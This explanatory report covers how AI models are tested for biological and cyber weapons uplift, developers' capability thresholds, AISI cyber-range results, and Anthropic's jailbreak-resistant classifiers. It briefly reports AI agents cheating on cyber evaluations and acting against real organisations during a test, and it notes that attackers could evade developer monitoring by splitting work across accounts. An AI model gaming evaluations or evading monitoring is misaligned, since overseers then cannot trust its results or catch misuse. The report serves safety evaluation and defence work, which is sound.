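*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the team arranged for them to run without safety classifiers.

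Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They had five tasks. The three core tasks followed one another and modeled how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Participants learned the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

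Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The models made no detectable difference on this measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, though. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people succeeded in either group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but it does not show that the models were useless.

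AI showed signs of helping with individual tasks. In a task that involved growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (80% and 63%) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

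Because each task had given so little data, Hong and colleagues then combined all five in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, but they estimated a probability of about 86% that it helped. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had fixed beforehand.

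The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because anyone who reached a late step was also counted at the earlier ones. Still, the result fits their view that the models helped people start and get further, even when they didn't finish.

### Why the models did not help more

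The trial offers some evidence for both sides of the tacit knowledge dispute. As Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted, most participants failed despite having a fully equipped laboratory, eight weeks and models that did well on biology benchmarks. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task.

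But the researchers had expected that task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or an AI model, so practical skill was less of a barrier there than experts had supposed.

The models did worse on a task that involved choosing the right pieces of DNA. They often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the correct ones. Bad information was at least part of the reason these participants failed.

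SecureBio and RAND have since reanalyzed the participants' conversations with the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. These findings make the original trial less reassuring, because better models can correct wrong advice much more easily than they can teach manual skills. The reanalysis can't show how many more people would have succeeded with the right advice. That would take another laboratory trial, and as of autumn 2026 nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models.

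### Choosing a step from these results

The trial did not find an effect on the whole sequence, but AI could still have been useful for parts of it, because a single hard step can stop people from finishing even if they do better on the others.

For example, suppose novices complete three tasks with probabilities of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.4. By the product formula from the previous section, 6.6% of them complete all three, the same share as in the trial's internet group. (Only the first probability is close to a measured one. I chose the other two to give that total.) If AI raises the first probability to 0.69, as it may have done in the cell-growing task, the total rises to 8.3%. In a group of 77 people, that is about one more success, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from luck.

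Now suppose a later model gives better advice on the second task, raising that task's probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6. The total becomes 17%, twice what it would be if only the first task had improved. The earlier gain on the first task also matters more, adding about three percentage points instead of less than two. Small gains on the easier parts can therefore accumulate unnoticed until a hard part becomes easier.

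If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing them all. But the uncertainty compounds too, and at the ends of the credible interval, the chance of completing all three could fall by more than half or rise eighteen-fold. The upper figure is unrealistic, because people can't become 2.62 times as likely to succeed at a task that many of them already complete. The calculation mainly shows how little we can learn from the trial about a complete attack.

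The clearest gain was on a task that most novices could complete without help, so a developer that guarded the step its model helped with most would not have protected a hard step. A better candidate is a step where few people succeed without help, partly because they lack information, and where models' advice is improving. The DNA task fits this description reasonably well. A guard on such a step might prevent little misuse when the developer first tests it but become important with the next model.

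Even this conclusion is tentative, because participants chose which tasks to work on and some tasks opened only after they had completed others. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the results for any single task. The conclusion also applies only to novices like these. A trained biologist might have found the DNA task easy, or recognised the wrong advice and asked again.

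### Thresholds for known and novel weapons

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before this evidence is complete. They use thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, and the Opus 5 card defines both.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to deploy it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the "scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model could develop a novel weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

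CB-2 therefore assumes that the bottleneck is specialist expertise. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right that the skill lies in teams and organisations, a project might still fail even if a model replaced the specialist. CB-1 makes no such assumption, so the assessor has to work out which kind of help would count as significant.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on a policy-tracking site, records that CB-2 previously referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but it seems more demanding because a model could speed up such a team considerably without replacing a world-leading specialist.

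OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can carry out the full process through connected laboratory equipment without human involvement. Full automation would make much of the dispute over tacit knowledge irrelevant, since the attacker would no longer need the manual skill.

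During 2026, Anthropic came closer to concluding that its models had reached the higher threshold, CB-2. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model had probably crossed CB-1. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the new model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

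A developer can treat a model as CB-1 without having found that novices can build weapons with it. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident either way about Opus 5, and that it applies the corresponding protections, including real-time classifiers, as a precaution. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but acknowledged uncertainty. This caution is reasonable given the evidence. If a developer waited for a laboratory trial to prove that novices could succeed, it would learn the answer long after releasing the model.

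The reasoning about CB-2 is less satisfactory. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold largely because it was weaker overall than Mythos 5. But Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, so the conclusion depends on other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger, and on the June judgement about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described as much less clear. Comparing each model with the previous one also allows the gradual drift described in the first section.

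The automated tests for CB-2 provide evidence about a model's ability to do design work. In one, the model studies measurements of biological sequences and then proposes better sequences. Opus 5 did better on average than three quarters of the 57 skilled people who attempted the same task. Anthropic calls this kind of test a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator. The test covers only part of the design stage of a project, whereas the CB-2 threshold extends from design to deployment.

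### Why the physical stages go untested

Most public evidence about AI and biological weapons concerns information, as a comparison of the main kinds of test makes plain.

| Test | Information | Tacit knowledge | Materials and facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Yes | Only what fits in words or images | No |
| Anthropic's trial of attack planning | Yes | No | On paper only |
| Computer tasks in Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
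| Laboratory tasks in Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, because the researchers supplied them |

The planning trial in the second row shows how limited even tests with human participants can be. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers, of which only Anthropic had a reported trial of this kind. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte then graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in such trials, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But the graders could judge only whether a plan looked workable, because nobody had to carry it out.

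Developers don't always run even this kind of trial. Anthropic's early 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" among the biological tests. For Opus 5, Anthropic used only automated tests, explaining that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5 and so did not justify more expensive work with human participants.

This imbalance exists partly because laboratory studies take more time and need specialized facilities. A developer can put a list of questions to a new model in an afternoon and repeat the test for the next one. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory for eight weeks, and newer models had replaced the ones they studied by the time they published in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at one of its meetings saw this as a general problem. They said that testing lags behind what models can do, and that the variability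 of biology and the role of tacit knowledge make measurement even harder.

Low success rates make trials more expensive because they require more participants. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need two groups of roughly 250 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, by a standard calculation with a one-sided test. The two groups together would be more than three times the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues. Researchers can learn more from fewer people by recording their progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did, but they then have to judge how much partial progress matters.

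Safety is a firmer limit on what researchers can test. They can let novices practise on a harmless virus in a supervised laboratory, but they can't responsibly let them try to obtain dangerous materials, set up a hidden laboratory, or build a weapon. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Adding any of these requirements would probably have made success rarer in both groups. It is unknown whether AI would have helped with them, and this will probably remain unknown for the later stages of a weapons project.

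The assessor can still study some of the missing parts separately. A trial could test, for example, whether people can identify and budget for ordinary equipment, or whether a team can keep a harmless project going after a member leaves. The second kind of trial would directly address Ouagrham-Gormley's claims about organisations, which no published benchmark seems to do. There may soon be more money for such work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, and it will struggle to judge whether it has met that aim from question-and-answer tests alone.

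## Finding the hard steps in cyber offence

Researchers can test cyberattacks much more fully than biological ones because they can run an attack from beginning to end. They can build an imitation company network, give an AI model a goal inside it and record how far the model gets. These tests carry some danger. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

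That should make the hard steps easier to find. But so far the main methods have picked out different steps, and the strongest models have begun to complete whole simulated attacks.

### What each stage costs an attacker

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, sets out a four-part procedure. Assessors collect typical attacks, identify the bottlenecks (the stages that take attackers the most resources), test a model on those stages, and estimate how much it reduces the resources needed. These bottlenecks have tended to limit sophisticated attacks to well-resourced groups, so a model that let attackers get through one with few resources could let many more people attack.

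To choose typical attacks, the researchers examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They settled on seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic, attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws, and two kinds of attack on websites. They preferred types that seemed likely to benefit from AI, so the seven don't represent cybercrime in general.

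Ten security experts at Google then studied thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards. They estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI, and what else the attacker would have to pay for. The researchers converted the days into money and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least a tenth of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
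|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (learning about the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery (getting the software to the target) | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control (directing it from outside) | 3 | 6% |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 2 | 3% |

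The share for actions on objectives falls to 11% without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, which cost far more than the others.

These shares limit how much an attacker can save when AI makes one stage cheaper. Halving the cost of weaponization would make the average attack about 18% cheaper, while making installation free would save only 3%. A designer with no other evidence should look first at weaponization.

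However, the survey measured how much effort an attack would take a security expert at Google, who is much more skilled than most criminals. A stage that takes that expert two days may be impossible for someone with less training, but the survey would count it as requiring little effort.

In the third part of the procedure, the researchers tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, with a limit of 30 commands each. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. That score is out of date, but the pattern of results is still useful. The model solved 40% of the tasks about staying undetected, its best result, but only 6% of those about exploiting flaws. Staying undetected matters mainly at installation and command and control, the two cheapest stages in the survey. As with the cell-growing task in biology, the stage where a model does best may not be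 the one that holds attackers back.

The fourth part remains mostly a proposal. The researchers wanted to score how much time or money a model saves at each stage, but they published solve rates and a chart of potential savings, without measuring what anyone actually saved.

### What experts expect AI to change

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the effect of AI on each step directly. The lead researchers work at SaferAI, and the team applied its general risk-modelling method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states.

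Each of the nine risk models calculates expected harm much as Anterola and colleagues do, but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. It calculates the chance of success with the product formula, using steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics". Murray and colleagues first estimated every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task from one of two cyber benchmarks.

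Answering that question means extrapolating a long way, from a puzzle with a known answer to a real company's network. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues approached made the judgement. Each had to supply about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. This takes weeks or months, so for the other scenarios the researchers used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 given five different invented backgrounds. One human expert checked the simulated experts' answers for implausible values.

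In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were much lower, so the human experts expected a far larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

In the models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, probably in part because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The estimates may also be going out of date. Murray and colleagues set current AI at 55% on one of their benchmarks, whereas Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% in July 2026.

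According to the summary of results, AI helps most with three tactics: initial access (getting into the network), execution (running the attacker's own code there), and impact (the damage itself). The detailed analysis adds privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions) and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others), but shows no consistent pattern across the scenarios. In some scenarios, AI appeared to make initial access less likely to succeed.

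The ranking depends partly on how much room each step has for improvement. Murray and colleagues score a step by how many times AI multiplies its chance of success. The success rate of a step that attackers complete half the time can at most double, while that of a step they complete 85% of the time can rise by less than a fifth. To save the experts' time, the researchers didn't ask them about steps with success rates of 85% or higher.

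### Results from simulated networks

AISI takes a more direct approach with its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model works towards a goal by itself, with the usual software tools. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps leading to the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a tester can see how far an unsuccessful run got.

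Models improved quickly. In Anterola and colleagues' compilation, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, though with a smaller budget than later models had. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 11 in late 2025. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven incomplete runs must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

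GPT-5.5 soon followed, completing two runs out of ten according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three completed runs out of ten for GPT-5.5 and six for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three attempts out of ten. GPT-5.5's change from two to three means little with so few runs, but no model had finished either range before April.

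AISI's tests of single skills had become too easy by then. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the six longest, each of which AISI estimated would take an expert at least eight hours. An assessor can therefore now learn more about where a frontier model would get stuck by testing it on a whole attack than by testing one stage at a time, as the Google DeepMind procedure does.

Where a model gets stuck also depends on how long the tester lets it work. AISI measures this in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%, and results were still improving at 100 million. So a step that looks like a bottleneck may only be where the model ran out of tokens.

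Evaluators may also credit a model with steps it didn't complete. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This doesn't invalidate the range results, but evaluators have to check how a model reached the goal before concluding that every step on the intended route was easy for it.

### Why the methods disagree

Anterola and colleagues noticed that two of these sources point to different steps. Murray and colleagues find some of the largest uplift at initial access and execution. AISI's study of its ranges, which tested models that predate Mythos Preview, found the bottlenecks at lateral movement and exfiltration (getting data out of the network). The Google DeepMind survey's answer differs from both.

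| Source | What it measures | Steps that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* | Cost to a skilled person without AI | Weaponization, reconnaissance |
| Murray and colleagues | How much experts expect AI to raise the chance of success | Execution, impact, initial access |
| AISI's range study | Where AI agents fail | Lateral movement, exfiltration |

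Each source measures something different, so these results contradict each other less than they seem to. For example, a model that was very good at getting into networks would produce a large uplift at initial access and no failures there.

The methods also couldn't have found all the same steps. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access, so they can't show whether gaining access is a bottleneck. The nine experts may not have estimated how much AI would help with exfiltration, one of the two steps that AISI found hardest. In the ransomware scenario, as Anterola and colleagues reproduce it, the value for exfiltration is exactly 0.85, which may be the value without AI. Anterola and colleagues also point out that ransomware and network takeover are different attacks, with different decisive stages.

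Uplift is closer to the right measure for deciding where to place a guard on a model, because a guard can only remove help that the model gives. If a model doubles the chance of completing a step, a perfect guard on that step halves the attack's chance of success. At a step where the model always fails, a guard has no help to remove yet, though it may be worth preparing one for the next model.

The uplift estimates are also limited for this purpose because Murray and colleagues compare attackers who have AI with attackers who effectively have none. A frontier model's advantage over weaker models may be largest at a different step.

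### Why multiplying the estimates went wrong

The sources disagree about more than which step is hardest. Anterola and colleagues worked out the chance of completing an attack in two ways. First they took the step values from the ransomware scenario and multiplied them:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

In order, these are initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement, collection (gathering the data), exfiltration and impact. The second figure, 0.60, is about seven times the first. It came from the range, where the newer version of Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten. Anterola and colleagues call the difference an open modelling question and use the range result in their estimates of harm.

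Ten runs is a small sample, but luck probably doesn't explain the gap. The exact 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten runs is about 26% to 88%, which excludes the product. The interval for the earlier version's three successes is about 7% to 65%, which includes the product, so the disagreement became clear only with the newer version.

Some of the gap comes from comparing different attacks. The range begins inside the network and ends with the theft of data, so initial access and impact don't belong in the comparison. Without them, the product rises to 0.17. The range also had no defenders, whereas the estimates describe attacks on real companies. And if the borrowed values are for attackers without AI, part of the remaining difference comes from the model's help.

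The dispute over bottlenecks explains much less. Anterola and colleagues tried higher and lower success probabilities for lateral movement and exfiltration, and the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12. Even if the attacker always succeeded at both steps, the product would be only 0.15.

Multiplication also turns modest errors into large ones. The five steps that do belong in the comparison have a geometric mean (the appropriate average for numbers that are multiplied together) of about 0.70. To give a product of 0.60, the mean would have to be about 0.90. So an expert who was 20 percentage points too pessimistic about each step would underestimate the figure for the whole attack by a factor of more than three, even though no single estimate was obviously wrong.

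This makes the product a poor way to judge how dangerous a model is. Choosing which step to protect is easier, because the designer only needs to know which values are lowest. But initial access, execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement all have values between 0.50 and 0.70, so errors of 20 points could make any of the four the lowest.

Expert estimates are therefore good enough for a shortlist but not for a final choice. To make that choice, a tester could run the same model on a cyber range several times, withholding its help at a different step each time, and see which restriction lowers the completion rate most. This would measure each restriction's effect without requiring anyone to guess a probability. The tester would have to let the model use whatever other sources an attacker could use, or every restriction would look more effective than it is.

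### What remains hard when a model can finish

AISI responded to the complete runs by spending five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models received an objective and no hints. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had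 not seen on its earlier ranges.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but nobody monitoring it, and it was small, with no cloud services or ordinary users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warned that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

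Mathur reports that AISI thinks an attacker would still have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace the target's defenders. Of these obstacles, the developer fully controls only its own safeguards and monitoring.

There is little evidence on initial access because the ranges have mostly left it out. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. If models do much worse from outside, initial access will be a strong candidate for a guard. If they do about as well, it will be hard to argue that any technical step of this attack is a bottleneck for someone with an unrestricted frontier model.

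Defenders matter because they can stop an attacker who fails from trying again. "The Last Ones" didn't penalise a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. If a model finished 30% of its runs, an attacker who could try five times would succeed at least once 83% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. The price wouldn't deter many people, since the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder range cost $168. But if the target noticed the first failed attempt and closed the way in, the attacker's chance of success would stay at about 30%. A company's security team can therefore limit retries on its own network, as a developer does by closing an account after one blocked request.

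An attacker who depends on a frontier model for every step has only one bottleneck, which is finding a model that will cooperate. Guarding a single step can still work, even though the model can do them all, but the designer can't tell which step to guard from the model's own success rate. The designer has to know which step the attacker couldn't complete using the best alternative to the model.

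For this reason, tests of weaker models are more useful for deciding where to put safeguards than tests of the newest one. If the best open-weight model reliably fails at a stage of a cyber range and a frontier model reliably passes it, the frontier developer has found a step worth protecting. The developer has to repeat the comparison often, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months on cyber tasks.

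A model that conducts a whole attack also leaves more evidence than one that answers a few innocent-looking questions. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted over 15 hours and used 73 million tokens. If an attacker ran it through the developer's service, the developer could see each stage follow the last instead of inferring the goal from a fragment. An attacker could hide this by dividing the work among accounts or models, but would then have to coordinate the pieces and would lose some of the benefit of having one agent do everything. Even with the longer record, the developer couldn't be sure the user was an attacker, since a security tester working with the owner's permission would leave a very similar one.

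### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A step can be a bottleneck to scaling even if an attacker can already complete it. If a criminal group can carry out a step by hand ten times a month, a model that did it a thousand times would remove the bottleneck without giving the group any new ability. A guard on that step would reduce the number of attempts but wouldn't change each attempt's chance of success.

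The word "existing" is also vague. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but Anterola and colleagues note that the cyber threshold doesn't specify a baseline. If a weaker model has already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether a stronger model that also removes it meets the threshold.

The "Critical" level is more demanding. A model with suitable tools qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level.

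The results from Zero Energy came three months later. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says that the models' behaviour supported OpenAI's judgement about both versions of Astra. The test fits the second way of qualifying fairly well, because the models were given only an objective and found a route that nobody had planted, though the head start and the absence of human defenders make the fit imperfect. The test has less bearing on the first way, which concerns many real systems.

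Other developers draw the line differently. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds. Anthropic never set a threshold for cyber and dropped cyber from its policy in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues show the effect in April, when OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added further safeguards, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the range but had no threshold to cross. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but its policy didn't require it to.

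Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate on "The Last Ones" is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed token budget and number of runs. They would apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval so that one lucky run can't trigger it. But with the type of interval they choose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule. The fixed budget is more useful, because without it a developer could stay under the threshold by ending its tests early.

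A developer can use a whole-attack threshold like this to decide when to act, but not which step to guard. OpenAI's definitions are more helpful because both single out finding and exploiting flaws. The Google DeepMind researchers also describe finding unknown flaws as extremely difficult and dependent on deep expertise, and in their survey, preparing attacks took the most resources of any stage. Finding and exploiting flaws is probably the best-supported candidate for a guard in cyber offence, although no test on a cyber range has yet shown that attackers would fail at that step without a frontier model's help.

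The hard part of cyber offence may also be two steps, finding flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anterola and colleagues cite a project in which AI agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, so the ability to find flaws is already becoming less scarce. They also cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks, with a less clear advantage at finding them. If that pattern holds, a frontier model developer would have more to withhold at the second step than at the first.

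## Blocking a hard step that also has honest uses

Once a developer has chosen a step to guard, such as turning software flaws into working attacks, it needs a rule it can apply to millions of requests from strangers. Developers usually use a narrow classifier, which lets through everything outside a single category. But honest people also need help with many of the steps that developers want to guard.

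### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic applied them as a precaution, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It designed them for a threshold much like the later CB-1, but one that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists before deciding what to block. It concluded that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves "one or more bottleneck steps". It also concluded that AI would add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes over repeated conversations.

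Anthropic therefore aimed the measures at long weapons workflows. In its announcement, it limited them further to help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models", meaning marginal uplift. It deliberately left out single facts that are commonly available, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. The classifiers may still block a question like that, but Anthropic doesn't count it as a failure if they don't.

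An attacker who needs help with a long workflow has to get past the classifiers repeatedly over weeks, so Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work reliably across many questions. It worries less about tricks that make the model much less capable, because the answers would be of little use.

At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic hasn't published which threats it prioritized, for fear of encouraging misuse. This precaution is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether the rule covers the right step. Experts have previously misjudged which steps are hard.

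### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules that sorts uses of the model into three groups: those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but are also relevant to the threats in question. In a chemistry example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

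Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial requests and answers for each group. Real requests for help with a biological weapon are rare, so a developer would struggle to collect enough. The middle group probably matters most, because the classifier learns where the boundary is from examples close to it. Anthropic then trains a language model on the examples to block harmful exchanges and allow permitted ones.

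The trained classifier produces a score, and the developer has to choose how high a score triggers a block. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated their test classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A lower cut-off would have flagged more attackers but also more honest users.

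Next, testers try to get past the classifier, and the developer runs it on live traffic to see whom it blocks. The developer uses both results to build the next version. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered trick within days or weeks. Correcting a rule that blocks too many honest people can take longer, because the developer may have to rewrite the rule itself.

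### Ten million requests a day

A small difference in the refusal rate can affect a lot of people. Suppose a model receives 10 million honest biology requests a day. A topic-wide rule that blocks 5% of them would block 500,000 requests a day, while a narrow rule that blocks 0.1% would block 10,000.

Now suppose attackers send another 100 requests a day for help with the guarded step, and the topic-wide rule stops 99 of them while the narrow rule stops 90. The topic-wide rule stops nine more malicious requests but also blocks 490,000 more honest ones. It could still be the right choice if one of the nine might lead to a pandemic. But if the developer wants staff to review blocked requests, and each person can review 200 a day, the narrow rule would need about 50 reviewers and the topic-wide rule 2,500. Under either rule, more than 99% of the reviewed requests would be honest.

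The average also doesn't show whose honest requests are refused. Suppose specialists who work close to the guarded step make 100,000 of the honest requests, and all 10,000 of the narrow rule's false refusals affect them. The rule would then refuse one in ten of their honest requests and none from anyone else in biology.

### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic's first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it used 23.7% more compute and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

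The 2026 version uses less computation because most conversations get only a quick first check. While a model writes an answer, it produces internal values that the developer can read with almost no extra computation. A simple formula called a linear probe turns these values into a suspicion score, and only suspicious conversations go on to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe. The first stage can flag too many conversations, since it only decides which ones get a closer look.

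Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The oldest checked requests and answers separately, while the others checked each answer together with the request that led to it, which makes a disguised exchange easier to recognise. In this table, a "serious failure" means an attack that drew detailed answers to most of the test questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the oldest | Serious failures per million test attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
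|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers judged separately | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Judged together | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Judged together, in two stages | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computing overhead. Anthropic estimates that the final version would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, so overhead is no longer a good reason to leave such a guard off. The evidence on security is weaker, because testers found one serious failure in over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, and a rate based on one failure could easily be due to luck.

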